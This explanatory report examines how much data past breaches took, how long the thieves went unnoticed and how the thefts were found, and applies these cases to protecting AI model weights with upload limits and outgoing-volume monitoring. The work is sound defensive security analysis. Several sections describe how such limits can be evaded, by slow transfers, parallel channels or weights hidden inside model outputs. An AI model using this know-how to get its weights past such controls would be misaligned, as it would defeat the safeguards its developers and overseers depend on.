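# Volume, duration and detection of large data thefts, and what they suggest about the theft of AI model weights

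## How data theft is measured and why the record matters for AI model weights

Data theft is the copying of information out of an organisation by someone with no right to take it. The transfer itself is called exfiltration. The thief may be an intruder in another country or an employee with a valid password, and may take anything from a few documents to many terabytes. The original files normally stay in place, so the victim may not notice the theft for months.

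An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The weights of the most capable models fill very large files, and a thief has to get all of that data out, so defenders might hope to notice the theft. The size and speed of past thefts of other kinds of data offer one way to test that hope. These thefts form a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case is likely to go.

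### From entry to discovery

A large theft usually starts with entry, for example through a stolen password or a software flaw. The intruder then searches the network for data worth taking, gathers and compresses it in one place inside the network (known as staging), and sends it out. The victim discovers the theft last, if at all, and often learns of it from someone outside the organisation, such as the police, a researcher or the thief. This is known as external notification. Not every theft has all of these steps. An employee already has access, and someone copying directly from a cloud database may not need to stage the data.

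Volume is the amount of data stolen. Dwell time runs from the intruder's first access to discovery. The transfer window is the period in which the data left. The average rate is the volume divided by the transfer window, given here in megabits per second.

Dwell time and transfer window are easy to confuse, and using the wrong one can greatly distort an estimate of transfer speed. In an invented example, an intruder logs in to an engineering firm's network on 1 March, looks around for three months, and on 1 June packs 300 gigabytes of drawings into archives on a little-used server. The archives leave the network between 10 p.m. on 4 June and 4 a.m. the next day, and the police alert the firm on 15 September. The dwell time, from first login to discovery, is 198 days. The transfer window, when the data was leaving the network, is six hours, so the average rate is about 111 megabits per second.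 Dividing the volume by the dwell time instead would give 0.14 megabits per second, which is too low by a factor of nearly 800.

We can therefore infer from months of access how slowly the data could have been taken, but almost nothing about how fast it was taken. This intruder had time to send the drawings out so slowly that hardly any alarm would have detected it, but chose to take them in one night.

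One conversion is worth remembering. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, or eight trillion bits, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so one terabyte in 24 hours is about 93 megabits per second. Other combinations scale from there:

| Volume | Sent in 1 hour | Sent in 24 hours | Sent in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | 222 Mbit/s | 9.3 Mbit/s | 0.3 Mbit/s |
| 1 terabyte | 2,222 Mbit/s | 93 Mbit/s | 3.1 Mbit/s |
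| 10 terabytes | 22,222 Mbit/s | 926 Mbit/s | 31 Mbit/s |

An office line of one gigabit per second could just about carry ten terabytes in a day.

Average transfer rates don't show short bursts, though. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured the traffic between two AI servers with a counter read every 15 seconds. During training, data crossed the link in short bursts at close to its full speed, but the graph showed a steady rate of around 2 gigabytes per second.

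### Where a volume figure comes from

Volume figures come in three grades of reliability. A logged volume is a byte count taken from traffic or access records, such as a firewall's count of the data each machine sent or a cloud provider's record of each download. It is the most reliable grade if the logs cover the whole transfer and the intruder did not tamper with them.

A reconstructed volume is an estimate that investigators make after a theft, based on files, queries or recovered archives. It is least reliable when they have to infer what the thief took from what the thief could reach or opened. If an intruder had access to a two-terabyte file server and left behind one 40-gigabyte archive, an investigator could reasonably defend quite different estimates.

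A claimed volume rests on the thief's word. Many such figures come from double extortion, in which a ransomware gang encrypts a victim's data, steals a copy and threatens to publish it. The gang has an incentive to exaggerate how much it took. Reported volumes can be wrong for other reasons too, but the grade is the first thing to check.

Compression makes figures of all three grades ambiguous, because a figure may refer to the files as stored on the server or to the smaller archives that crossed the network. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) reports that gzip, a common compression program, reduces text such as Wikipedia to about 33% of its original size. At that ratio, anyone measuring outgoing traffic would count a terabyte of documents as a third of a terabyte.

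### What a defender can watch

Outgoing-volume monitoring counts the bytes leaving a machine or network and raises an alert or blocks traffic when the count exceeds a threshold. It doesn't need to interpret the data. Other defences inspect the content of what leaves, for instance for card numbers or documents marked confidential, but encryption can hide that content. Some monitor destinations and react when a server connects to an address it has never contacted before. Others monitor behaviour on a machine or in a database, such as an account that normally reads ten customer records a day and suddenly requests all of them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin distinguish between volume and content in their own setting, where a bandwidth limit uses only the amount and rate of communication, while a network tap typically collects the content.

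The size of a theft and whether it was detected are not enough to show how well monitoring outgoing data volume works. If a database administrator spots a strange query and uncovers a theft of two terabytes, monitoring the database worked, but the case gives no evidence that monitoring outgoing volume would have caught the thief. A two-terabyte theft that nobody noticed is evidence against volume monitoring only if the victim was doing it, and many victims may have set no threshold.

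A threshold also has to be higher than the organisation's normal traffic, which comes in bursts. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, a cluster that was only answering users' requests stayed below a limit of 1 megabyte per second, except at the start, when loading the model onto the chips exceeded it. This was traffic inside the cluster, but backups and software releases cause similar bursts in the traffic leaving the network. For a company that sends out 50 terabytes on an ordinary day, one more terabyte is a rise of 2%.

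### Model weights and the argument from size

The research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would want the weights above all. The weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training, and a thief who has them can skip all of that. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which are cheap compared with training, and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. The architecture contains far less information than the weights, and an engineer could memorise it.

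The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual numbers) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte each, two terabytes at two bytes, and half a terabyte at half a byte, which some developers use to save memory. RAND estimated that the frontier models of 2024 took up terabytes and assumed that this makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent". An AI company's other secrets are not this large. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, points out that ideas about how to train models can leak in a conversation or from a visible screen.

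Ryan Greenblatt made the fullest case for using the size of model weights to protect them in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), from the AI safety group Redwood Research. He observes that weights are much larger than emails, source code or the text that servers mostly need to send out when they run a model for customers. A developer might therefore cap the total upload from those servers at a level that leaves enough room for the text but too little for the weights, even if an attacker has taken over every computer behind the cap.

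Whether this works depends on the ratio between all the text a model sends out over its life and the size of the model. Greenblatt starts from a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, under which a developer trains on about 20 tokens (word fragments) for every parameter. He expects a company's best model to handle at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as it saw in training, and perhaps far fewer, since heavier use would have justified training a better model. He concludes that the number of tokens may be similar to the number of parameters, though this is the favourable end of his range, and the other end is 2,000 tokens per parameter. Many of these tokens are the users' own input, which never has to leave the data centre, and the output compresses well. A weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, would sit outside the protected zone and predict what the strong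 model is about to write, so that only the corrections need to cross the boundary.

In his worked example, a future 100-terabyte model writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. At 1 bit per token, they take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model. In a small experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token but thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures.

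Even where a model's text output takes up more data than its weights, Greenblatt thinks stealing the weights is difficult. The thief has to send them either as a large volume of fake customer traffic or hidden inside real answers, where users might notice a drop in quality.

Greenblatt puts about 25% on the claim that the scheme can, fairly cheaply, ensure that attackers cannot extract the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, for example by walking out with a drive. He puts about 60% on the weaker claim that serious effort at compressing outputs and restricting uploads is a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. Both estimates are for a facility designed around an upload limit. Past thefts are more direct evidence on a different question, how likely a company with ordinary monitoring would be to notice a terabyte leaving. Greenblatt says that he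 is not a security expert, that he had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours on the topic and that no specialist had reviewed the post.

### The dispute over rate limits

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from the leading AI companies, and reported a "heated debate" over limiting the output rate of systems that have access to the weights. Some called it an "incredibly useful prevention tool" that need not interfere with legitimate use. Others said that it does not work and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND does not report how many experts held each view, so it is unclear whether they were almost evenly split or only a few dissented.

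Part of the disagreement may be about what the limit is for. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. A limit just loose enough for the customers' text, our 93 megabits per second, would therefore let the whole model out in one day. A year of text would be 365 times the size of the model, or 33 times after their best lossless compression, which shrinks chatbot text to 9% of its size. The daily terabyte comes from all of OpenAI's models, not just the best one, so the ratio for a single model would be somewhat lower. Even so, on these numbers Greenblatt's strong version, a cap on the lifetime total, looks out of reach for a heavily used model unless compression gets far better.

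The limit still delays a theft, and Rinberg and colleagues treat that delay as time for detection and response, one day without compression and around ten with it. Without any limit, a thief who can take everything at once need not care about being caught, because the weights are gone before anyone can react. A reader objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours while a thief used the whole connection. The reply was that somebody definitely would. A careful thief would use a smaller share of the connection and need longer.

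The limit also has to cover the whole site. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 needs to send about 1.4 megabytes per second at most. At that speed, a thief would need eleven days to copy out the weights, at two bytes per parameter. A thief who controls eleven such groups could send a different piece through each and finish in one day.

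In a later comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt called the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because developers, OpenAI in particular, had turned to smaller models and to spending more computation on each answer. He thought the change was modest, because the long reasoning behind such answers can stay inside the data centre. He did not restate the 25% or 60% figures. Another reader has since argued that models would start growing again in 2026, which would strengthen the case for upload limits. Estimates exchanged by readers and Rinberg range from 1 to 10 terabytes for a model, with the same range for a data centre's daily text.

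In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" controls on outgoing bandwidth in *Activating ASL-3 protections*, among more than 100 security measures. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very hard to get the weights out before detection, which implies that they were not yet that low. Its February 2026 risk report lists the bandwidth controls first among ten notable safeguards for its "multi-terabyte model weights", with the modest aim of making large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. Anthropic designed its security programme to protect against most non-state attackers, and the programme's scope excludes spy agencies with novel attack methods.

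RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more drastic approach, with purpose-built sites that can withstand attacks from the most capable states. The sites would have strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, but acknowledges that limited connectivity and fixed software make them unsuitable for general use. The published summary does not mention the dispute over rate limits.

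## Government inquiries into the OPM, Equifax and SingHealth breaches

Government inquiries have produced some of the most detailed accounts of large data thefts. A congressional committee or formal inquiry can demand internal emails, technical reports and server logs, and can question the engineers who were on duty. This evidence is usually enough to establish when the intruder got in, whose password they used and who noticed first. Investigators can also settle disputes by checking what a witness remembers against an email from the same week.

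However, an inquiry's legal powers cannot recover traffic that nobody recorded. If the victim's equipment did not record how much data left the network, investigators can identify the databases the thief queried and work out how many people were in them, but they have to estimate the volume stolen or leave it out. Inquiries are therefore much better sources for dates and for how the theft was discovered than for the volume of data taken.

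### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014–2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US federal government's human-resources agency, held personnel records and the files from background investigations of federal employees and contractors. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* traces how attackers stole both.

In March 2014 a third party told OPM about a breach, and the agency began monitoring the intruder. While being watched, the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that these documents would help an attacker understand how the systems fitted together, and might include account or machine names. OPM expelled the intruder on 27 May, unaware that on 7 May someone had used a contractor's credentials to gain a second foothold, which survived the clean-up.

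| Date | Event | Time until discovery on 15 April 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2014 | Second foothold, with a contractor's credentials | 343 days |
| July–August 2014 | Background-investigation data leaves | 7½ to 9½ months |
| December 2014 | Personnel records leave, from an Interior Department data centre | 3½ to 4½ months |
| Around 26 March 2015 | Fingerprint data leaves | About 20 days |

In July 2014, responding to press reports about the earlier intrusion, OPM acknowledged that material had left its network but said that none of it was personally identifiable. Thieves were stealing the background-investigation files that same summer. The agency eventually announced that the thieves had taken the personnel records of 4.2 million people and background-investigation data on more than 20 million.

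Although the dates are well documented, the dwell time depends on where one starts counting. It is about 11 months from the May 2014 foothold, 16 from the December 2013 activity that the committee's evidence ties to this theft, and 33 from the first known hostile access of any kind, in July 2012. The attackers took the background files within two months at most, but the transfer rate cannot be calculated because the committee's timeline gives no byte count for any of the stolen data.

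OPM detected the intruders on 15 April 2015, when it found an encryption certificate on its network that it did not recognise. Websites and servers use certificates to identify themselves when they set up an encrypted connection. This one belonged to traffic with opmsecurity.org, a malicious domain whose name looks like the agency's own. Someone had registered the domain in April 2014 under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. OPM could see the certificate because security hardware it had installed earlier had a function for encrypted traffic.

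Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer at OPM, traced the traffic to malware on two servers. The malware was "beaconing", or sending short signals to a machine the intruders controlled. Its file was disguised as part of the McAfee antivirus program, which OPM did not use, so Saulsbury was immediately certain it was malicious.

Beacons are too small to be found by looking for large transfers. The committee dates the last beacon to opmsecurity.org to March 2015, and OPM's director of security operations, Jeff Wagner, recalled that the lead engineer would have been going through logs. The analysts may therefore have been looking at records of beacons that had already stopped. By then the attackers had taken all three sets of data. The committee doesn't mention any threshold on outgoing volume at OPM in its timeline, so the case doesn't show how well one would work.

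### The dispute over who found the OPM breach

CyTech Services, a vendor of forensic software, also claimed to have discovered the breach. In June 2015 its employees told House Intelligence Committee staff that they had demonstrated their product at OPM in April. They said they had connected a server loaded with their tools to the agency's system and run a scan, which found known malware and some unknown processes. The Intelligence Committee's leaders passed the claim on to the Oversight Committee, noting that their staff had not verified it.

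At a hearing the next day, OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, testified that the agency already knew about the breach and had let CyTech run the scan to see whether its product would also find it. Representative Michael Turner called this "highly suspicious". Her explanation does sound like an excuse, and it would have been hard to choose between the two accounts on testimony alone.

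The documents support OPM's account that it found the malware before CyTech's demonstration. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, set them out in a letter (2016) after an investigation that covered thousands of pages and several transcribed interviews. Wagner emailed Seymour on 17 April that staff from Cylance, a different contractor, were coming to help because their tool had found the malware. CyTech's demonstration came later, five or six days after the discovery. A report dated 24 April by US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, also put the discovery before the demonstration. CyTech's president, Ben Cotton, described three processes posing as McAfee, which matched what OPM had already found. Saulsbury said CyTech "didn't detect anything that we didn't already know".

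Cummings signed the letter without the committee's Republican chairman, Jason Chaffetz, who declined to join, so it is not a bipartisan finding. Still, the committee's own timeline also credits a contractor in OPM's security operations group with raising the alarm, and an email written before the demonstration is strong evidence for that account. CyTech probably did find the malware independently, several days later and without knowing that someone else already had. Either way, the breach was discovered through malware, and neither side claimed to have noticed the data leaving.

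### Equifax, 2017

The Equifax theft is closer to a test of network monitoring, because the company had bought a device to inspect its traffic but it was not working. Equifax compiles credit histories on consumers and sells them to lenders and others. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reconstructed the theft in *Data Protection* (2018) using documents from Equifax and its security consultant, interviews with officials and a visit to the company's data centre in Georgia.

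On 8 March 2017 US-CERT published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used package for building web applications. Equifax forwarded the warning to an out-of-date mailing list of administrators, so it never reached the people who should have fixed the flaw. Two days after the warning, unidentified intruders scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They confirmed that they could run commands there but took nothing.

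The theft itself began on 13 May. Attackers entered through the same website, which gave them access to three databases, and searched from there for more. They found a store of personal data that also held unencrypted usernames and passwords, which gave them access to another 48 databases. They ran about 9,000 queries on the 51 databases, and some of those queries returned personal data. They then sent the results out in small increments over standard encrypted web connections. The attack lasted about 76 days and exposed the data of at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere.

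Equifax had a device that should have inspected that traffic, but the device needed a valid digital certificate to decrypt it. The certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, and the device, which was misconfigured, let encrypted traffic through uninspected instead of blocking it. Equifax therefore went about a year without inspecting encrypted traffic, including the weeks of the theft.

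On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate. Once inspection resumed, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, such as system commands running in abnormal ways. Equifax blocked the internet addresses behind the requests, but saw more suspicious activity the next day and took the website offline.

The expired certificate explains why Equifax could not inspect the contents of the traffic, but not why nobody noticed its volume, since a device can count bytes without a certificate. If Equifax had any alarm on outgoing volume, the theft did not set it off. Taking the data in small increments would help avoid such an alarm, because each transfer looks like somebody loading a web page, and a threshold on single connections does not detect a large total that builds up slowly. A limit on the total sent over weeks might have caught the theft, depending on how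 much the website normally sent.

Counting queries looks more promising than either. Equifax officials told GAO that the company had not limited how often someone could query a database, and that 9,000 queries was many more than normal operations needed. Spread evenly over two and a half months, that is nearly 120 queries a day.

GAO did not independently verify Equifax's security controls, so most of this is the company's own account. Equifax had little reason to invent a lapsed certificate, but its statement that the attackers blended in with regular activity is more self-serving and fits poorly with its admission about the number of queries. The sequence of commands is better supported, because the attackers left the system logs intact and investigators could use them to reconstruct what had happened. Equifax also used the logs to identify which records the attackers had retrieved. GAO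 reports the number of queries, databases and people involved in the theft, but not the volume of data in bytes.

### SingHealth, 2018

Staff at SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics, noticed the thief's queries. The government convened a Committee of Inquiry under Richard Magnus, a retired senior judge, on 24 July 2018 and released its public report in January 2019, according to *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019) from MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry. The committee sat for 22 days and took evidence from 37 witnesses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Staff lapses and IT system vulnerabilities are key reasons behind SingHealth cyberattack*.

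The SingHealth committee dated the whole attack from 23 August 2017 to 20 July 2018, in a passage reproduced in *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019). The intruders were at work for about ten months before they reached the patient database. Between late June and early July 2018, they copied the personal particulars of almost 1.5 million patients, which took no more than about three weeks. Averaging the transfer over the whole attack would understate its speed by a factor of at least fifteen.

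Database administrators raised the alarm in the SingHealth breach after noticing suspicious queries. The minister responsible singled out their vigilance when presenting the findings to parliament, in MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019). An administrator knows roughly which queries a hospital's software sends in a normal week, so a query from the wrong machine, or one that retrieves patient records in bulk, stands out regardless of its size in bytes.

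The staff who noticed signs of the attack worked for Integrated Health Information Systems, the agency that ran the hospitals' computers. According to Healthcare IT News, the committee found that they lacked the awareness, training and resources to appreciate what their findings meant for security. It also faulted some of the people in key incident response and reporting roles. Any alert, including one on outgoing volume, is useful only if the person who receives it understands it and can act before the transfer ends.

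The warning of the SingHealth breach had come from the patient-record database. In its *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack*, Singapore's health ministry announced that this database now had activity monitoring, which gives fuller alerts and blocks queries from unauthorised sources. The ministry planned to extend the monitoring to the country's other public healthcare groups by mid-2019.

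### The French tax administration, 2026

Eight years later the French state missed two data thefts in one summer. At 13:50 on 12 August 2026, someone using the name Zerobytes announced on an online forum that they had stolen data from the national tax website. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told the tax administration less than three hours later. The next morning Zerobytes published details covering nearly 353,000 individuals and 252,000 businesses and professionals, and claimed a second theft, of land-registry data.

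The prime minister ordered an audit, and ANSSI's *Rapport d'incident* (2026) gives the chronology. The attacker took the first set of data seven weeks before the announcement. The attacker had several dozen staff passwords, which malware had probably collected from computers that the administration did not manage, and had reached the government's internal network through another ministry. The attacker took the second set between 27 July and 8 August, after getting around the one-time codes sent by email by compromising a private land surveyor's computer. The second set covered nearly 435,000 households, according to a Senate finance committee note cited in The Hacker News' *French Tax Data Theft Using Stolen Staff Passwords Went Undetected* (2026).

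The security team nearly caught the first theft. Following its routine for stolen passwords, it reset the password of the account behind the attacker's sessions of 23 and 24 June and checked what the account had done on one portal. But the data had left through another portal, ADER, which the team did not monitor, so it missed the theft. ANSSI adds that too many accounts were compromised for the team to examine each one thoroughly.

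ANSSI lists abnormal volumes among the warning signs, along with night-time logins, malicious internet addresses and automated copying on an industrial scale. No mechanism connected these signs. The agency's summary does not specify whether "volumes" means bytes or the number of records opened. Either could have been measured, but nobody was doing so on that portal.

ANSSI acknowledged that it had also failed to detect the theft. Its sensors sit where the government network connects to outside networks, which is where one would measure outgoing volume. When it released the report, ANSSI explained that it had no access to the logs of individual applications, no useful network indicators of this attacker, and no detection rules for this kind of threat. An alert set to trigger above a certain number of outgoing bytes would hardly have helped there, because the theft involved little text and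 a national government produces a lot of traffic.

In August, the ministry in charge had blamed the failure to notice the attack on the attack's sophistication, according to The Hacker News. ANSSI found that the attack was unsophisticated and described a trivial chain of weaknesses. A stolen password was enough to log in, and sensitive applications were open to the whole government network. ANSSI was partly investigating itself, which would normally be a reason for caution, but an agency protecting its reputation would have had reason to agree with the ministry.

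The count of victims also changed, and Bitdefender's *French tax authority breach exposes data of 678,000 people and businesses* gives the government's August figure, which is about 73,000 higher than the total in ANSSI's report. The planned remedies include thresholds inside the applications on how much data a user can access, a form of volume monitoring that works on records at the source.

### Why a grave theft can be a small one

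Text takes up little space. This section assumes one kilobyte per person for a name, address, date of birth, identity number and a few other details, which is generous for plain text. The SingHealth records would then fill 1.5 gigabytes, which an office line of one gigabit per second could send in 12 seconds. The first French haul would fill about 0.6 gigabytes, and OPM's 4.2 million personnel records would fill 4.2 gigabytes. Records on Equifax's 145.5 million people would fill 146 gigabytes, and sending them over 76 days would take an average of 0.18 megabits per second. Even if each record were ten times as large, the average would stay below 2 megabits per second.

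OPM's background investigations are the most likely exception. If each file were 100 kilobytes, 20 million files would total two terabytes, which would take about 3 megabits per second to transfer over two months. But the attackers need not have taken the files in that form, and compression would shrink them.

The harm from these breaches is not proportional to the amount of data stolen. MDDI reports that the SingHealth intruders specifically and repeatedly targeted the records of Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong, and one patient's record may be smaller than a photograph. An identity number is as useful to a fraudster when stolen alone as when stolen with a million others, so a thief who is interrupted early still gets something of value. Breach laws reflect this by counting the people affected rather than the bytes taken.

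Model weights differ on both points. Stealing a tenth of the SingHealth records would still have exposed 150,000 patients, but a tenth of a model's weights will not run. A one-terabyte model is also nearly 700 times the size of the SingHealth records on the estimate above. An alarm that could not have detected 1.5 gigabytes leaving the network might well detect a terabyte, so the lack of network alarms in these cases is weak evidence against monitoring outgoing volume to protect weights.

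The length of time the intruders went undetected is less reassuring. A thief who went unnoticed for as long as Equifax's attackers could take the whole terabyte at an average of 1.2 megabits per second, about a thousandth of the same office line's capacity.

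## Ransomware thefts with published forensic findings

The inquiries into OPM, Equifax and SingHealth produced good dates for the thefts but not the number of bytes stolen. Both are more often available in ransomware cases because of how the gangs make money.

### How double extortion works

In double extortion, a ransomware gang steals files the victim would pay to keep private, then encrypts the victim's computers. It demands payment for the decryption key and for a promise not to publish the files. If the victim doesn't pay, the gang may auction the files or post them online.

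This sequence makes the theft easy to date. Encryption stops people working, so the victim usually finds out within hours, and the gang needs to finish copying before then. Unlike a spy, who can take a database and stay hidden for another year, an extortionist has to tell the victim what happened, and often does so within days of the theft, while the traffic records are still recent. If the gang publishes the files, investigators can also measure their volume.

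The evidence still has gaps. Some gangs delete logs and destroy servers. Victims rarely publish what their logs showed, so most of the detail comes from regulators and courts. The British Library is an exception, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, praised its openness in a *Statement on British Library’s 2023 ransomware attack* (2025). These cases also cannot show what share of thefts monitoring stops, because a company that cuts off a transfer after two gigabytes has little to report and gives a regulator little to punish.

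### The British Library, 2023

The British Library's *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024) includes a rare measurement of outgoing traffic taken by an organisation other than the victim or the thieves. The ransomware gang Rhysida carried out the theft.

The first trace of the British Library's attackers dates from 23:29 on 25 October 2023, on a server that outside contractors and the Library's administrators used for remote access. By 23:32 they were moving around the network. The Library's monitoring system automatically blocked the suspicious activity at 00:21, and the IT security manager received an alert at 01:15. The manager extended the block, ran a vulnerability scan that found nothing, and watched the activity log. In the morning the infrastructure team found nothing obviously malicious in the logs, so they reset the password of the blocked account and unblocked it. The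 Library now believes that this first visit was reconnaissance.

At 01:30 on Saturday 28 October, 440 gigabytes left the Library's network, and nobody acted on it. At 07:35 a member of the technology team could not get onto the network, and the Library began treating the problem as a major incident. Jisc, which provides the Library's internet connection and monitors its traffic, identified the unusually high volume from the night before only after the Library raised the alarm.

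The Library gives a time for this traffic but no duration. If the transfer began at 01:30 and ended by 07:35, it averaged at least 160 megabits per second. If it took only an hour, it averaged nearly a gigabit per second.

The gang stole about 600 gigabytes, or just under half a million documents. The Library equates this with the 440 gigabytes of traffic but does not explain the difference. Compression to 73% of the original size could account for it, and so could a second transfer at another time. Roughly 60% of the content came from whole sections of the finance, technology and personnel teams' drives. The gang found most of the rest by searching for file and folder names containing words such as "passport". It also used the Library's own administrative tools to back up 22 databases, then stole the copies.

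Because Rhysida destroyed so much, the Library doubts it will ever know exactly when or how the gang got in. Jisc's figure came from outside the damaged network, which is a good reason to count bytes where an intruder cannot reach.

A volume alarm would have had a fair chance of limiting this theft. At 160 megabits per second, an alarm set at 50 gigabytes would have gone off after about 40 minutes, before nearly nine-tenths of the data had left. But someone would have had to respond at 2:10 on a Saturday morning. On the night of the first visit, the automatic block came 54 minutes before the alert reached a person, so an automatic cut-off would probably have saved more data than a message to the manager would have.

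### Capita, 2023

Capita, a British outsourcing company, administers pensions and handles recruitment and documents for other organisations. The ICO fined it £14 million over the theft of data on 6.7 million people. The timeline in the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) draws on an incident report by Microsoft and another by Capita.

| Time (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file |
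| 22 March, 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder logs in with a powerful administrator account |
| 24 March, 18:07 | Capita isolates the computer, 58 hours after the alert |
| 28 March | Capita finds suspicious activity on three devices and takes them offline |
| 29 March, 09:22 | Capita starts its major-incident process and calls in forensic specialists |
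| 29 March, 17:26 | Data begins to leave |
| 30 March | The main transfer begins, of about 973 gigabytes |
| 31 March, 00:22 to 06:07 | The intruder deploys ransomware |

The intruder first sent data out over the channel used to control Capita's machines, which carried only 1.76 gigabytes in all. For the main transfer, the intruder switched mostly to Rclone, a free program that many administrators use legitimately to copy files to cloud storage. If the 973 gigabytes took all of 30 March to transfer, the average rate was 90 megabits per second, less than a tenth of the capacity of a one-gigabit line. The rate would have been higher if the transfer took less time.

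Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. The ICO checked 16 comparable security services and found that their targets averaged slightly over an hour. But Capita had one analyst per shift, and in every month since November it had responded to fewer than 30% of these alerts within an hour. It told the ICO that the team had been facing unusually many alerts. The team did receive twice as many high-priority alerts as usual that March, but it had done worse in December and January, when there were fewer.

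Capita and the ICO also disagreed about the first minutes. Capita maintained that its software had stopped the malicious process automatically. The ICO found this hard to reconcile with Capita's earlier answers, though it acknowledged "some immediate automated action" in its press summary, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). Either way, the process ran long enough to download the intruder's tools.

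The ICO concluded that isolating the computer within four hours would probably have prevented the theft. The timeline supports this, since the intruder needed more than four hours to get the administrator account.

The final two days are more relevant to outgoing-volume monitoring than the 58-hour delay. Capita had declared a major incident eight hours before the first data left, and the bulk of the theft began only the next day. The company knew it had an intruder and had engaged specialists, yet nearly a terabyte still got out. If Capita had restricted outgoing traffic as soon as it declared the incident, it might have stopped most of the theft, but it would also have disrupted services to its clients.

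The volume was easier to establish than the number of victims. Capita's figures in January 2024 added up to about 4 million people. By September the total had risen to 6.7 million, after Capita removed duplicates from one group and added previously unanalysed pension records to the other.

### Genea, 2025, and Colonial Pipeline, 2021

An intruder also took nearly a terabyte from the Australian fertility company Genea in a day. The dates come from a court order that Genea obtained to stop anyone from spreading the stolen data. According to teiss' *Termite ransomware group claims massive data theft from Genea's systems*, the intruder entered on 31 January 2025 through a Citrix server, a common tool for remote access, then reached the main file server and the patient-management system. On 14 February the intruder sent 940.7 gigabytes to a server at the cloud company DigitalOcean, an average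 of 87 megabits per second if spread over 24 hours.

Genea became aware of suspicious activity that same day, according to its statement in The Nightly's *Genea Fertility cyber attack*. It did not specify whether this was before, during or after the transfer, so the case could be a near miss or a discovery that came too late to matter. *Major IVF provider Genea suffers 'cyber incident'* (Dissent, 2025) recorded that the gang, Termite, claimed only about 700 gigabytes. Gangs do not usually claim less than the victim reports, but the difference suggests that Genea had not simply repeated the gang's number. The precision of 940.7 gigabytes and the named destination suggest that the figure came from a traffic log, though the press accounts do not give its basis.

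The Colonial Pipeline theft has the shortest reported transfer window but much weaker evidence. Colonial, which carries nearly half the US East Coast's fuel supply, shut its pipeline on Friday 7 May 2021 after a ransomware attack. Bloomberg News' *Colonial Hackers Stole Data Thursday Ahead of Pipeline Shutdown* reported that the gang, DarkSide, had taken nearly 100 gigabytes in two hours the day before, an average of roughly 110 megabits per second.

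The figure came from two unnamed people involved in Colonial's investigation. They may well have seen the logs, and they had less reason to exaggerate than DarkSide did, but outsiders cannot check the figure. Bhalla (2021) repeated it for Reuters and credited it to Bloomberg, so the Reuters story does not independently confirm it. Colonial had not replied to either news agency's request for comment when they published. Neither story mentions an alarm.

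### Medibank, 2022

The Australian Information Commissioner's *Concise Statement* (2024), which opened a court case against Medibank, a large Australian health insurer, alleges that a thief took about 520 gigabytes of the company's data between around 25 August and 13 October 2022. Medibank intended to defend the case, according to iTnews' *Medibank taken to court by Australia’s privacy watchdog*. The filing describes no encryption, so the extortion seems to have relied on stolen data alone. A victim whose computers have not been locked could take longer to notice an attack.

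The intruder got in with a contractor's password. The contractor had saved it in a browser profile at work, the browser copied it to a personal computer, and malware stole it from there. Medibank's remote-access system did not require a second proof of identity.

On about 24 and 25 August, Medibank's security software sent alerts about the intruder to a security team's email address. According to the Commissioner, neither Medibank nor its service provider properly assessed or escalated these alerts or further ones over the following weeks. On 11 October, 47 days after the alerts of 25 August, the team examined a high-severity alert about changes to files needed to exploit a known flaw, and called in an outside firm, Threat Intelligence.

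Medibank still did not know that customer data had left its network. On 16 October a Threat Intelligence analyst noticed "a series of suspicious volumes of data" going out. Outgoing volume therefore revealed the theft, but three days after the data had stopped leaving. On 19 October the thief contacted Medibank and began supplying samples.

The theft of 520 gigabytes over 49 days averaged about 1 megabit per second, or 10.6 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about three months. The analyst's wording suggests that the data left in batches, each of which would have been faster than the average, but the filing does not give their sizes. A threshold of 50 gigabytes a day would have detected the theft if the data left in a few large batches, but not if it left at a steady rate.

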